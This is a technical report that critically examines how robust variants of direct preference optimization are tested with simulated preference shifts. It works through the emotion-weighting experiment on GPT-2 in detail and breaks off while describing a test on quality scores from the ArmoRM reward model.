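# Simulated preference shifts as tests of robust direct preference optimization

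## What a simulated preference shift is and what it should test

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on choices between pairs of answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first fits a separate reward model to score answers and then trains the language model to earn high scores. Both methods learn from a fixed collection of past choices, but the people who later use the model may choose differently. Since 2024, several research groups have published variants of DPO that are meant to keep working well when this happens. Researchers usually test such a variant with a simulated shift, meaning they alter either the training preferences or the evaluation preferences in a known way so that the two differ.

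### From a choice between two answers to a training loss

Preference data begin with a prompt, the text that a user types. A language model writes two answers to it, and a person marks the better one. That mark is the label. Suppose the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a shirt, and one answer is a single line while the other is a page of steps. Some readers want the line and others want the page. (In many experiments no person is involved at all: a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score, supplies the label.)

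Most of this work assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that one answer wins depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

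Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 raises the better answer's chance to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. The model uses one reward function for everybody, which is a strong assumption. If half the readers insist on the one-line answer and half insist on the page, the model represents them exactly as it would represent readers who don't care either way.

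DPO gets from here to a loss in three steps. Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for the policy (a language model, regarded as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability) with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model as it stood before preference training. That problem has a known solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

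where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, and what remains contains only probabilities that the language models themselves supply. Fitting these to the labels by maximum likelihood means minimizing the DPO loss:

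$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log(1+e^{-m})\big],\qquad m=\beta\log\frac{v(y_w)}{v(y_l)},\qquad v(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$. The factor by which training has changed an answer's probability is $v(y)$, and $m$ is the margin. At the start, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta=0.1$, if training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the margin rises to 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63.

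The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, which becomes a problem when the population changes. A model that has learned its training population's tastes very confidently does badly on people with the opposite tastes. At a margin of 3, for example, the loss is 0.05 if the test label agrees with the training label and 3.05 if it doesn't.

### Which part of the data each simulation changes

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, write the distribution that generates the training data as a product:

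$$P(x,y_1,y_2,c)=\underbrace{\mu(x)}_{\text{prompts}}\;\underbrace{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)}_{\text{answers}}\;\underbrace{p(c\mid x,y_1,y_2)}_{\text{label}}.$$

Each training example consists of a prompt drawn from $\mu$, two answers drawn from some policy $\pi$, and then a label $c$, drawn given the prompt and answers, that records which answer won. The test distribution factorizes in the same way, and any of its factors can differ from those in training. In this report, a preference shift changes the label probability for a given prompt and pair of answers, and a prompt shift changes only $\mu$.

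| Simulation | What the researcher alters | Factor that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Score weights | The mixing weight $\alpha$ in a score $\alpha r_1+(1-\alpha)r_2$ that combines two objectives | Label probability |
| Annotator groups | The share of each group in the data | Label probability, and also the prompts if the groups saw different ones |
| Label flips | The flip rate $\varepsilon$, the share of training pairs whose two answers trade places | Label probability, in the training data |
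| Prompts | The wording, topic or source of the prompts | Prompt distribution |

In the wine-stain pair, let $r_1$ measure completeness, on which the page of steps scores 2 points higher, and let $r_2$ measure brevity, on which the single line scores 1 point higher. The page's overall lead is then $2\alpha-(1-\alpha)=3\alpha-1$. At $\alpha=0.9$ the page leads by 1.7 and wins 85% of the time. At $\alpha=0.1$ it trails by 0.7 and wins 33% of the time. This is a contested pair because the majority preference reverses between the training and test populations.

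Changing the mix of annotators can also shift the measured preference without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 90% of one group and 20% of another prefer the page. The page wins 76% of comparisons when the first group makes up 80% of the annotators, and 34% when it makes up 20%.

Uniform label flips change the same factor as a new mixing weight does, but at rates below one half they create no contested pairs. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses a random-flip model of noisy annotation, in which a true preference probability $p$ becomes $(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)$. A flip rate of 0.3 takes the page from 85% to 64%. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, as the paper assumes, the favourite remains the favourite and only its majority shrinks. The test labels in such experiments also normally stay clean, so the simulation represents careless annotation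 more naturally than it does a new population of users.

A strict prompt shift makes laundry questions rarer without changing the wine-stain pair. In practice, the other factors are hard to hold fixed. A different dataset usually has different answers and annotators as well as different prompts, and even a paraphrase might change which answer a reader prefers.

The answer distribution gets the least attention. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) holds it fixed on the grounds that an existing dataset already contains the answer pairs. That is reasonable for evaluation on stored pairs. But Chowdhury and colleagues note that the training pairs come from the model before preference training. Once deployed, the trained model writes its own answers, so the answer distribution shifts with every deployment.

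### Why researchers simulate at all

The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives three reasons why users' preferences may differ from those in the training data: annotators disagree, the sample of annotators is biased, and tastes change over time. Xu and colleagues add differences in region, demography and language. Whatever the cause, testing a model against the shifted preferences would require labels from future users, which don't exist yet, so researchers simulate them.

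A simulated shift also has a known size. An experimenter can move $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 0.8 and then to 0.7, keep the prompts and answers identical, and measure how quickly each method's performance declines. Two real populations differ in many ways at once, and nobody knows beforehand how far apart they are. But the experimenter also chooses the direction of the simulated shift, and real preferences may not move in a direction that is easy to program.

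### Training against the worst case

Robust variants of DPO replace the average loss on the training data with the worst average loss over a collection of nearby distributions. Write $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the DPO loss on one labelled example $z$, $P^o$ for the training distribution and $D$ for a measure of distance between distributions. The robust objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{P:\,D(P,P^o)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

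The distributions within distance $\rho$ form the ambiguity set, and $\rho$ is its radius. When $\rho=0$, the objective is ordinary DPO. If the test distribution lies inside the set, its expected loss cannot exceed the worst-case value, but this bound is not guaranteed for distributions outside the set.

Published methods differ mainly in the choice of $D$:

- Total variation distance, which Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, or equivalently the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
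- Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and a set built on it around a dataset contains only reweightings of the examples already there.
- Wasserstein distance is the least cost of transporting probability from one distribution to the other when longer moves cost more, so a set built on it can include examples that resemble the training data without appearing in it.

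Xu and colleagues developed the Kullback-Leibler and Wasserstein versions of DPO, whose tests later sections discuss. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defines the ambiguity set without using a distance, as every possible mixture of known annotator groups. A mixture's loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so the worst mixture is the worst group, and the method trains on $\max_g \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_g)$, where $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the data from group $g$.

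The effect on a model is easiest to see when only the label is uncertain. Jian and Yang assume that a given pair's label can be flipped with probability up to $\rho$, and train against the worst case. When the margin is positive, the loss becomes the ordinary DPO loss plus $\rho$ times the margin. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but this one reaches its minimum at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$. That is 4.6 for $\rho=0.01$ and 2.2 for $\rho=0.1$. From $\rho=0.5$ upward, the best margin is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. Robustness of this kind limits the model's confidence, and a large radius does so by discarding information.

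Researchers disagree about which factors the ambiguity set should cover. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, object to sets around the whole joint distribution, because the worst case can then put its weight on prompts and answers that rarely occur, and the model is trained for those. They put the set around the label probability alone. They argue that developers control how they collect prompts and answers and can reduce the uncertainty there with more data, whereas people will keep disagreeing however many are asked. This argument is convincing for annotation noise but weaker for deployment, where users choose the prompts. Mandal and colleagues set out to guard against such a change in prompts. Jian and Yang give groups, prompts and labels a radius each, which avoids the choice but leaves more radii to tune.

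The simulation should therefore change a factor that the method covers. If a method covers only wrong labels, a poor result on new prompts doesn't refute its central claim, and a good result there needs some other explanation. Matching the size of the shift to the method's radius is harder. A change in $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 0.1 has no obvious equivalent radius, and researchers typically set the radius, or a penalty that stands in for it, by trying several values.

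### Mean reward, preference accuracy and judge win rate

Papers report success in three ways that are easy to confuse.

Mean reward is the average score a reward function gives to the trained model's answers. Computing it requires a known reward function, which simulations have because their designers specify it. Rafailov and colleagues could use mean reward where a sentiment classifier defined a good answer, but used GPT-4 as a judge for tasks whose true reward is unknown. The DPO objective is reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so even when the reward is known, the model with the highest mean reward may not be the one that best optimizes the objective.

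Preference accuracy is the share of labelled pairs with a positive margin, meaning that training has raised the probability of the preferred answer by a larger factor than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. Measuring it doesn't require the model to generate text. Ramesh and colleagues distinguish this from the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability, and the two can differ. If the reference policy gives the preferred answer a probability of one in a million and the rejected answer one in a thousand, doubling the first and halving the second makes the margin positive, but the rejected answer is still far more likely. Worst-group accuracy is the preference accuracy in the group where it is lowest.

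Judge win rate is the share of prompts on which a language model acting as judge prefers one system's answer to another's. It depends on both the judge and the opponent, so a win rate below 50% may only mean that the opponent was strong.

These measures need not rise together. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that a model with a lower DPO loss can have a lower win rate. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) treats ranking accuracy and win rate as separate quantities whose relationship needs measuring. In one test by Kim and colleagues with clean training labels, plain DPO won 43.8% of comparisons against the dataset's preferred answers and one setting of their robust method won 43.2%, but the robust method had the higher mean reward, 924 to 877. The 0.6-point difference in win rate could be chance, but which method appears better still depends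 on which measure is reported.

### Robustness gain

A robust method that beats DPO on shifted data may just be a better method. A penalty on large margins can reduce overfitting, for example, and so improve results on any test set. To isolate robustness one has to subtract the advantage that was there already. Let $A$ be any of the measures above:

$$\text{robustness gain}=\big(A^{\text{shifted}}_{\text{robust}}-A^{\text{shifted}}_{\text{DPO}}\big)-\big(A^{\text{unshifted}}_{\text{robust}}-A^{\text{unshifted}}_{\text{DPO}}\big).$$

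In an invented example, DPO has a preference accuracy of 70% on unshifted data and 60% on shifted data, and a robust method has 73% and 63%. The robust method leads by 3 points with or without the shift, and both methods lose 10 points when the preferences change, so the robustness gain is $3-3=0$. A paper that reported only the 3-point lead under the shift would be accurate but would not show this.

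The gain can also mislead in the other direction. A method that scored 60% and 55% would lose only 5 points to the shift and so have a gain of 5, despite being worse than DPO in both conditions. The gain therefore has to be read alongside the scores. The two advantages must also be in the same units before one is subtracted from the other. This fails for mean rewards if a simulation changes the mixing weight, because the shifted and unshifted rewards then come from different scoring functions, possibly with different spreads.

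All four scores are averages over a finite sample, and a different sample would give somewhat different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s)/n}$ for $n$ independent scores $s$, which becomes $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$ for scores of 0 or 1 with average $\bar{s}$. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. With 500 test pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 2.0 points and an interval from about 66% to 74%.

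A robustness gain combines four such averages, and if their errors are independent, their squared standard errors add. In the invented case, with 500 separate pairs behind each score, the standard error of the gain is 4.2 points. The interval extends about 8 points either way, so the estimate of zero would be compatible with a substantial gain or loss. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take roughly 8,500 pairs per score.

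Using the same test pairs for both methods makes the comparison much more precise, because a pair that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the difference. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates this effect for a coding test of 164 questions. The standard error of the difference between two typical models falls from 6 points to 4 when they are compared question by question, and to between 1 and 2 when each model's score on a question is also averaged over repeated attempts. A simulation that changes only the labels allows further pairing, because the shifted and unshifted tests can use the same prompts and answers. None of this accounts for randomness in training. Two runs of the same method with different random seeds produce different models, and measuring that variation requires training the models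 again, however many test pairs there are.

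## Changing the weights on two emotions

The easiest way to simulate a preference shift is to define a score with a mixing weight, train at one weight, and test at others. Xu and colleagues did this with a score that mixed fear and anger, using GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The test is simple enough that much of what it can and cannot show follows from a few lines of algebra.

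### The set-up

The experiment uses two copies of GPT-2. Xu and colleagues trained one as the reward model on the Emotion dataset, a collection of short texts that each carry one emotion label. They dropped the rare label "surprise" and kept sadness, joy, love, anger and fear. To create examples with several emotions, they joined up to three texts end to end and merged the labels. The reward model outputs a separate probability for each emotion, and it reached 84% accuracy on test texts. Its probability for anger is the first reward, $r_1$, and its probability for fear is the second, $r_2$.

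The other copy became the policy. It first learned to imitate the dataset's texts, and this version served as the reference policy. The prompts were the first four tokens of each text (a token is a word or a piece of one), such as "i have been feeling". For each prompt, the policy then wrote two continuations of up to 64 tokens. Four tokens rarely determine the emotion of a text, so a continuation can be frightened, angry or neither, and preference training changes which of these the policy tends to write.

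To rank the continuations, they combined the two rewards in two ways:

$$r_{\text{convex}}=\alpha r_1+(1-\alpha)r_2,\qquad r_{\text{geometric}}=r_1^{\alpha}\,r_2^{1-\alpha}.$$

Convex mixing is a weighted average, so a high score on one emotion can make up for a low score on the other. Geometric mixing allows less of this. With equal weights, a text with a fear score of 0.9 and an anger score of 0.1 gets 0.5 under convex mixing and 0.3 under geometric mixing.

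All training used $\alpha=0.1$, which gives fear nine tenths of the weight, and ran for 40 passes over the data with $\beta=0.1$. The evaluation then varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, where only anger counts, and recorded the mean reward of each trained model's texts.

### How far the labels move

Moving $\alpha$ does not reverse every preference. For two continuations $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $D_1=r_1(y_1)-r_1(y_2)$ be the difference in anger and $D_2=r_2(y_1)-r_2(y_2)$ the difference in fear. Under convex mixing the first text leads by

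$$\alpha D_1+(1-\alpha)D_2.$$

If $D_1$ and $D_2$ have the same sign, the lead has that sign at every weight, and no change in $\alpha$ can make this a contested pair. If the signs differ, setting the lead to zero gives the weight at which the favourite changes:

$$\alpha^*=\frac{|D_2|}{|D_1|+|D_2|}.$$

Suppose one text scores 0.8 on fear and 0.2 on anger, and the other scores 0.3 on fear and 0.6 on anger. Then $D_2=0.5$, $D_1=-0.4$ and $\alpha^*=0.56$, so the first text is still preferred at $\alpha=0.5$, but the second is preferred at $\alpha=0.6$. Under geometric mixing, the same formula holds with the logarithms of the score ratios in place of the differences, and the preference for this pair reverses earlier, at 0.47. If two texts differ a lot in fear and only slightly in anger, the preference can stay the same almost to the end of the sweep. For example, with $D_2=0.8$ and $D_1=-0.1$,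 the threshold is 0.89.

So the size of the change in $\alpha$ is a poor measure of how much the preferences have shifted. Two cheerful continuations with no fear or anger are about equally good at every weight. A better measure would be the share of pairs whose $\alpha^*$ lies between the training weight and the test weight, and it requires only the classifier scores that the experiment already produces.

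The label probabilities also change less than the switch in preferred text suggests. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1, so both mixtures do too, and the mixed rewards of two texts differ by at most 1. Every Bradley-Terry label probability therefore falls between 0.27 and 0.73. In the example, the more fearful text is preferred 60% of the time at $\alpha=0.1$ and 40% at $\alpha=1$. In the most opposed pair possible, pure fear against pure anger, the fearful text is preferred 69% and 27% of the time.

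The training labels are therefore very noisy. Even when one text is clearly better, at least 27% of the labels drawn from this model favour the worse one. If a robust method beats DPO here, it may be because it handles noise better, regardless of how well it handles the shift.

All of this assumes that the experimenters drew the labels at random, but the paper's description is inconsistent. In the main text, Xu and colleagues assign labels with the Bradley-Terry model. In the appendix, a "mixed metric derived from the predicted rewards" determines which text is chosen and which rejected, which reads more like ranking by score. Under ranking, a lead of 0.01 would produce the same certain label as a lead of 0.8, contested pairs would go from 100% to 0%, and the labels would contain no random noise. The DPO loss would then have no finite best margin, and 40 passes could push the policy far from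 where it started. Xu and colleagues have released their code, and the line that assigns the label should show which rule they used.

### WDPO and KLDPO

Both robust methods approximate their worst cases because there are no samples from the other distributions in the ambiguity set.

Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) adds a penalty. A Wasserstein set contains examples that differ slightly from the training examples, so the worst case depends on how steeply the loss rises when an example changes a little. That steepness is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input:

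$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WDPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\rho_o\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big\|\nabla_{z}\,\ell(z_i;\theta)\big\|^2}.$$

Text cannot change by small amounts, so Xu and colleagues take the gradient with respect to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens in the model. They also replace the square root with the squared gradient, because the original term is unstable on small batches. In the Emotion test, they set $\rho_o$ to 50, 75 or 100. These tuning constants don't translate into a range of $\alpha$ that the method covers.

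Kullback-Leibler DPO (KLDPO) weights each training pair in proportion to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, where $\ell_i$ is the pair's current loss and $\tau$ is a temperature, so the pairs that the model fits worst count most. At $\tau=1$, a pair whose loss is 1 higher than another's gets 2.7 times the weight, and at $\tau=0.5$ it gets 7.4 times the weight. The test used temperatures of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

With Bradley-Terry labels it is possible to work out where KLDPO is heading. Take a pair whose first text wins with probability $p$, and let $m$ be the margin in its favour. A label for the first text has loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ and a label for the second has loss $\log(1+e^{m})$. DPO balances the pull of the two kinds of label and settles at $m=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is exactly the reward gap. KLDPO multiplies each pull by the extra weight $e^{\ell/\tau}$. The ratio of the two weights is $e^{-m/\tau}$,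 so the new balance is

$$p\,e^{-m(1+1/\tau)}=1-p,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad m=\frac{\tau}{1+\tau}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The margin is half of DPO's at $\tau=1$ and a third at $\tau=0.5$. Since the margin is $\beta$ times a difference of log-probability ratios, shrinking it by a constant factor has the same effect as raising $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, KLDPO at $\tau=1$ therefore has the same target policy as ordinary DPO with $\beta=0.2$, and at $\tau=0.5$ the same as DPO with $\beta=0.3$.

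This derivation assumes plentiful labels, a model flexible enough to fit every pair, and weights that stay constant within each update, so a real GPT-2 trained on a finite dataset will depart from it somewhat. Still, it gives good reason to suspect that much of KLDPO's effect in this test is to keep the model closer to the reference policy.

WDPO has a similar tendency. As long as the trained model equals the reference policy, the margin is zero for every input, so its gradient is zero and there is no penalty to pay. The penalty appears only once the model has moved. (If the code differentiates through the trained model's embeddings alone, the gradient at the start is no longer exactly zero, and the argument is weaker.)

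### The results and a rerun

Xu and colleagues report that DPO performs best when the evaluation weight is close to the training weight and declines significantly as the evaluation weight moves toward anger. With both kinds of mixing, WDPO and KLDPO remain stable across the whole range and consistently outperform DPO under the shift. In their abstract, they call the improvement substantial.

"Performs best" could mean two things here. DPO may beat the robust methods near $\alpha=0.1$ and lose to them at weights further away, which would mean that robustness reduces performance near the training weight. Or DPO's own score may peak near the training weight while the robust methods score higher even there.

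Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, repeated the test to provide a baseline for their own methods. These methods build on REBEL, an algorithm that fits the size of the reward difference between two texts, whereas DPO uses only which text was preferred. On 64 held-out prompts, DPO and REBEL scored high at $\alpha=0.1$ and then declined linearly. WDPO and KLDPO showed "modest improvements in robustness" over DPO. The robust versions of REBEL showed larger gains, and the most stable version used the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance between distributions, to define its ambiguity set.

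The effect in the rerun had the same direction as in the original but was smaller. The rerun was not an exact copy, though.

| | Xu and colleagues | Sahu and Wells |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion scores | A separate probability for each emotion | Probabilities that sum to one, according to the appendix |
| Who writes the training pairs | The reference policy, once | The current policy, 64 new pairs in each of 40 rounds |
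| How often a pair recurs | In each of 40 passes | Only within its own round |
| Labels | Random in the main text, apparently ranked in the appendix | Random |

The reuse of pairs might explain the smaller gain. If a noisy label stays fixed for 40 passes, DPO can memorize the noise, and a variant that limits its confidence would then do better even without any shift. Drawing fresh pairs in every round mostly prevents this memorization. Testing this conjecture would mean changing one of these features at a time.

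In their main text, Sahu and Wells describe the same kind of classifier as in the original. But their appendix describes one trained to pick a single emotion per text, so its probabilities for anger and fear cannot add up to more than 1. Under that classifier, a perfectly level line, which requires equal average scores on both emotions, cannot be higher than 0.5.

Sixty-four prompts also leave a lot of sampling error. Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the standard error of a mean over 64 independent texts is at most $0.5/\sqrt{64}=0.0625$, and the 95% interval extends up to 0.12 on either side. For the difference between two methods with independent errors, the standard error is at most 0.088 and the interval extends up to 0.17 on either side. Testing both methods on the same prompts may reduce the error in that difference.

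These worst cases are probably not wildly pessimistic. A confident classifier scores most texts close to 0 or 1, and with such scores a mean of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.05. A gain of 0.05 or even 0.1 could therefore be chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take at most 2,500 prompts, which requires little compute with a model as small as GPT-2.

### A straight line from two averages

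The linear decline that Sahu and Wells observed is a property of the scoring formula. Let $J_1$ be the mean anger score of a policy's texts and $J_2$ their mean fear score. The policy was trained once and no longer changes, so under convex mixing its mean reward at any weight is

$$J(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha r_1+(1-\alpha)r_2\big]=\alpha J_1+(1-\alpha)J_2.$$

This is a straight line from $J_2$ at $\alpha=0$ to $J_1$ at $\alpha=1$, whatever the training method. It slopes downward whenever the policy's texts contain more fear than anger, which training encouraged by putting nine tenths of the reward weight on fear. If the evaluation uses new texts at each weight, the points will scatter around the line because of sampling error.

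A plot with a point at every tenth of $\alpha$ shows eleven points for each method, but only two are measurements, and the other nine follow from them. Outperforming DPO "consistently" over half the range is therefore a single result about $J_1$ and $J_2$. The points also share errors, so a lucky batch of angry texts raises the whole right-hand side of the line.

The difference between two methods is also a straight line. If the robust method leads DPO by $d_1$ on anger and by $d_2$ on fear, its lead at weight $\alpha$ is $\alpha d_1+(1-\alpha)d_2$. Its robustness gain relative to the training weight is then

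$$(\alpha-0.1)(d_1-d_2),$$

with the reservation from the previous section that a point of anger and a point of fear may not be equally hard to earn.

Because the two rewards are mixed convexly, the difference in reward between a robust method and DPO is a straight line in $\alpha$. The robust method therefore cannot lose to DPO at the training weight and beat it on both sides. If it loses at $\alpha=0.1$ and wins at $\alpha=1$, it must lose by even more at $\alpha=0$, where users care about fear alone. Its protection against a shift toward anger thus necessarily comes with a loss if preferences shift toward fear, though the plot hardly shows this because the training weight of 0.1 is so close to 0.

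Geometric mixing behaves differently. For a single text, $r_1^{\alpha}r_2^{1-\alpha}=r_2\,(r_1/r_2)^{\alpha}$ is an exponential function of $\alpha$. The policy's mean reward is an average of such functions, and its second derivative is

$$J''(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_1^{\alpha}r_2^{1-\alpha}\left(\log\frac{r_1}{r_2}\right)^2\right]\ge 0.$$

The curve is therefore convex, so it lies below the straight line between its endpoints. It could be exactly straight only if every text scored the same on both emotions, and then it would be flat. Sahu and Wells report the same decline under geometric mixing, but there it can be only approximately linear.

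The depth of the sag in the geometric curve depends on whether the two emotions occur together in the same text, which convex mixing does not measure. Suppose one policy writes two kinds of text equally often, one scoring 0.9 on fear and 0.1 on anger and the other the reverse. Its convex line is level at 0.5, but its geometric curve falls from 0.5 at the ends to 0.3 in the middle. A second policy, whose texts all score 0.5 on both emotions, stays level at 0.5 under both kinds of mixing, so only geometric mixing distinguishes the two policies.

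### How less training can look like robustness

Suppose that DPO scores 0.6 on fear and 0.2 on anger, and a robust method scores 0.5 and 0.3. These numbers are invented. The lines are

$$J_{\text{DPO}}(\alpha)=0.6-0.4\alpha,\qquad J_{\text{robust}}(\alpha)=0.5-0.2\alpha.$$

The lines for DPO and the robust method cross at $\alpha=0.5$. DPO is higher at the training weight, by 0.56 to 0.48, and the robust method is higher at $\alpha=1$, by 0.3 to 0.2. The robust method's line is half as steep, so it looks far more stable in a plot. Its robustness gain at $\alpha=1$ is 0.18.

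Now suppose that the reference policy, which has had no preference training, scored 0.4 on both emotions. The robust method is then exactly halfway between the reference policy and DPO. We could reproduce the robust method's line without a robust loss by tossing a coin for each prompt to choose between the DPO model and the reference policy. A DPO run that stops early or uses a larger $\beta$ might produce a similar line. The reference policy has the flattest line of all, because it never learned to prefer fear.

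The earlier result for KLDPO lets us calculate this effect in a small case. Suppose the reference policy writes purely frightened texts 10% of the time, purely angry texts 10% of the time and texts with neither emotion the other 80% of the time. The ideal policy for convex mixing at $\alpha=0.1$ multiplies these probabilities by $e^{0.9/\beta}$, $e^{0.1/\beta}$ and 1 respectively, then rescales them to sum to one. For KLDPO, $\beta$ is the larger value that matches its temperature.

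| Policy | Mean fear | Mean anger | Slope of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| KLDPO, $\tau=1$ (same as DPO with $\beta=0.2$) | 0.90 | 0.02 | −0.89 |
| KLDPO, $\tau=0.5$ (same as DPO with $\beta=0.3$) | 0.68 | 0.05 | −0.63 |

A lower temperature gives a flatter line and a better score at $\alpha=1$, as one would expect from a robust method. But an ordinary DPO run with a larger $\beta$ gives an identical line, and the untrained model scores better on anger than all of them.

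The flatter line can still be useful. If a developer doesn't know whether users will want fear or anger, staying close to the reference policy is a sensible precaution. It also follows from the worst-case theory, in the sense that a robust loss limits confidence. But DPO already has a setting that controls how far the model moves, so a new loss deserves credit for robustness only if it does better than adjusting that setting.

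The robust method might instead score higher on both emotions, say 0.65 on fear and 0.3 on anger against DPO's 0.6 and 0.2. It would then lead at every weight, including the one it was trained on. This is a useful result, and it is the one Xu and colleagues obtained if their robust methods were ahead throughout the sweep. It would mean that the methods trained a better model, which the robustness gain is meant to reveal. In this example, the gain at $\alpha=1$ is only 0.045, although the method's lead there is 0.1.

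An experimenter can separate these cases by using as a control a DPO model that has moved equally far from the reference policy. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, estimated by generating texts from the trained model and averaging $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over them. Training DPO with several values of $\beta$, or saving it at several points during training, gives models at different distances, each with its own fear and anger scores. Rafailov and colleagues made a similar comparison when they introduced DPO, plotting reward against this distance.

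Xu and colleagues gave DPO and both robust methods the same 40 passes and the same $\beta$, but equal training time doesn't mean the models moved equally far, because a loss that limits the margin will move a model less in the same number of passes. They included early-stopped versions of DPO in a separate test on larger models, and the Emotion test could use the same comparison.

If the matched DPO model has the same two scores as the robust one, the robust loss has achieved nothing that a different $\beta$ would not. If the robust model scores higher on both emotions at the same distance, it has learned the task better. Evidence for robustness in particular would be a robust model that, at the same distance, scores higher on anger and somewhat lower on fear than its DPO counterpart, even though anger had only a tenth of the weight in training. GPT-2 is small, and the comparison needs only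 two scores per model and a few thousand prompts, so it can be repeated over several random seeds.

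## Testing on quality scores left out of training

The emotion test used the same two scores for training and evaluation and changed only their weights. Xu and colleagues also tested a larger model using some evaluation scores that were left out of training. The model learns from two measures of answer quality, such as truthfulness and complexity, and the evaluation uses others, such as honesty. This resembles having new users who judge answers by a standard the developers never measured, provided that the left-out scores rank answers differently from the training scores.

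### Nineteen scores from one network

All the scores come from ArmoRM, a reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They started with a version of Llama-3 8B, a language model from Meta, that had already learned to predict which of two answers people prefer. For any prompt and answer, this network computes a long list of numbers, $f(x,y)$. Wang and colleagues froze the network and fitted 19 weighted sums of those numbers:

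$$r_k(x,y)=w_k^\top f(x,y),\qquad k=1,\dots,19.$$

Each sum predicts one kind of rating from an existing dataset, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Five of the scores come from HelpSteer, where 200 annotators in the United States rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Another five come from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and overall quality. The remaining nine cover safety, five aspects of computer code and three general ratings.

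A second stage combines the 19 into one overall score. A small additional network reads the prompt and chooses weights $g_k(x)$, which are never negative and sum to 1, so that safety can count for more when a prompt is dangerous and for less when it asks for help with algebra. The overall score is

$$R(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\,\big[r_k(x,y)-\lambda_k\,r_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\big].$$

Wang and colleagues use the subtraction because they found most of the scores to be "highly correlated with verbosity". They chose each $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected score has no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. The 19 individual scores keep whatever correlation with verbosity they had.

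### Training on two scores and testing on five

Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Meta's instruction-tuned model with about a billion parameters. The model wrote two answers to each prompt from *HelpSteer2* (2024), a successor to HelpSteer, and the equally weighted average of two ArmoRM scores determined which was preferred. After four training passes over the data, they scored each model's new answers on HelpSteer helpfulness, correctness and coherence, UltraFeedback honesty, and the overall score.

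They describe three of these five as unseen in training. That is correct for only one of their three training pairs:

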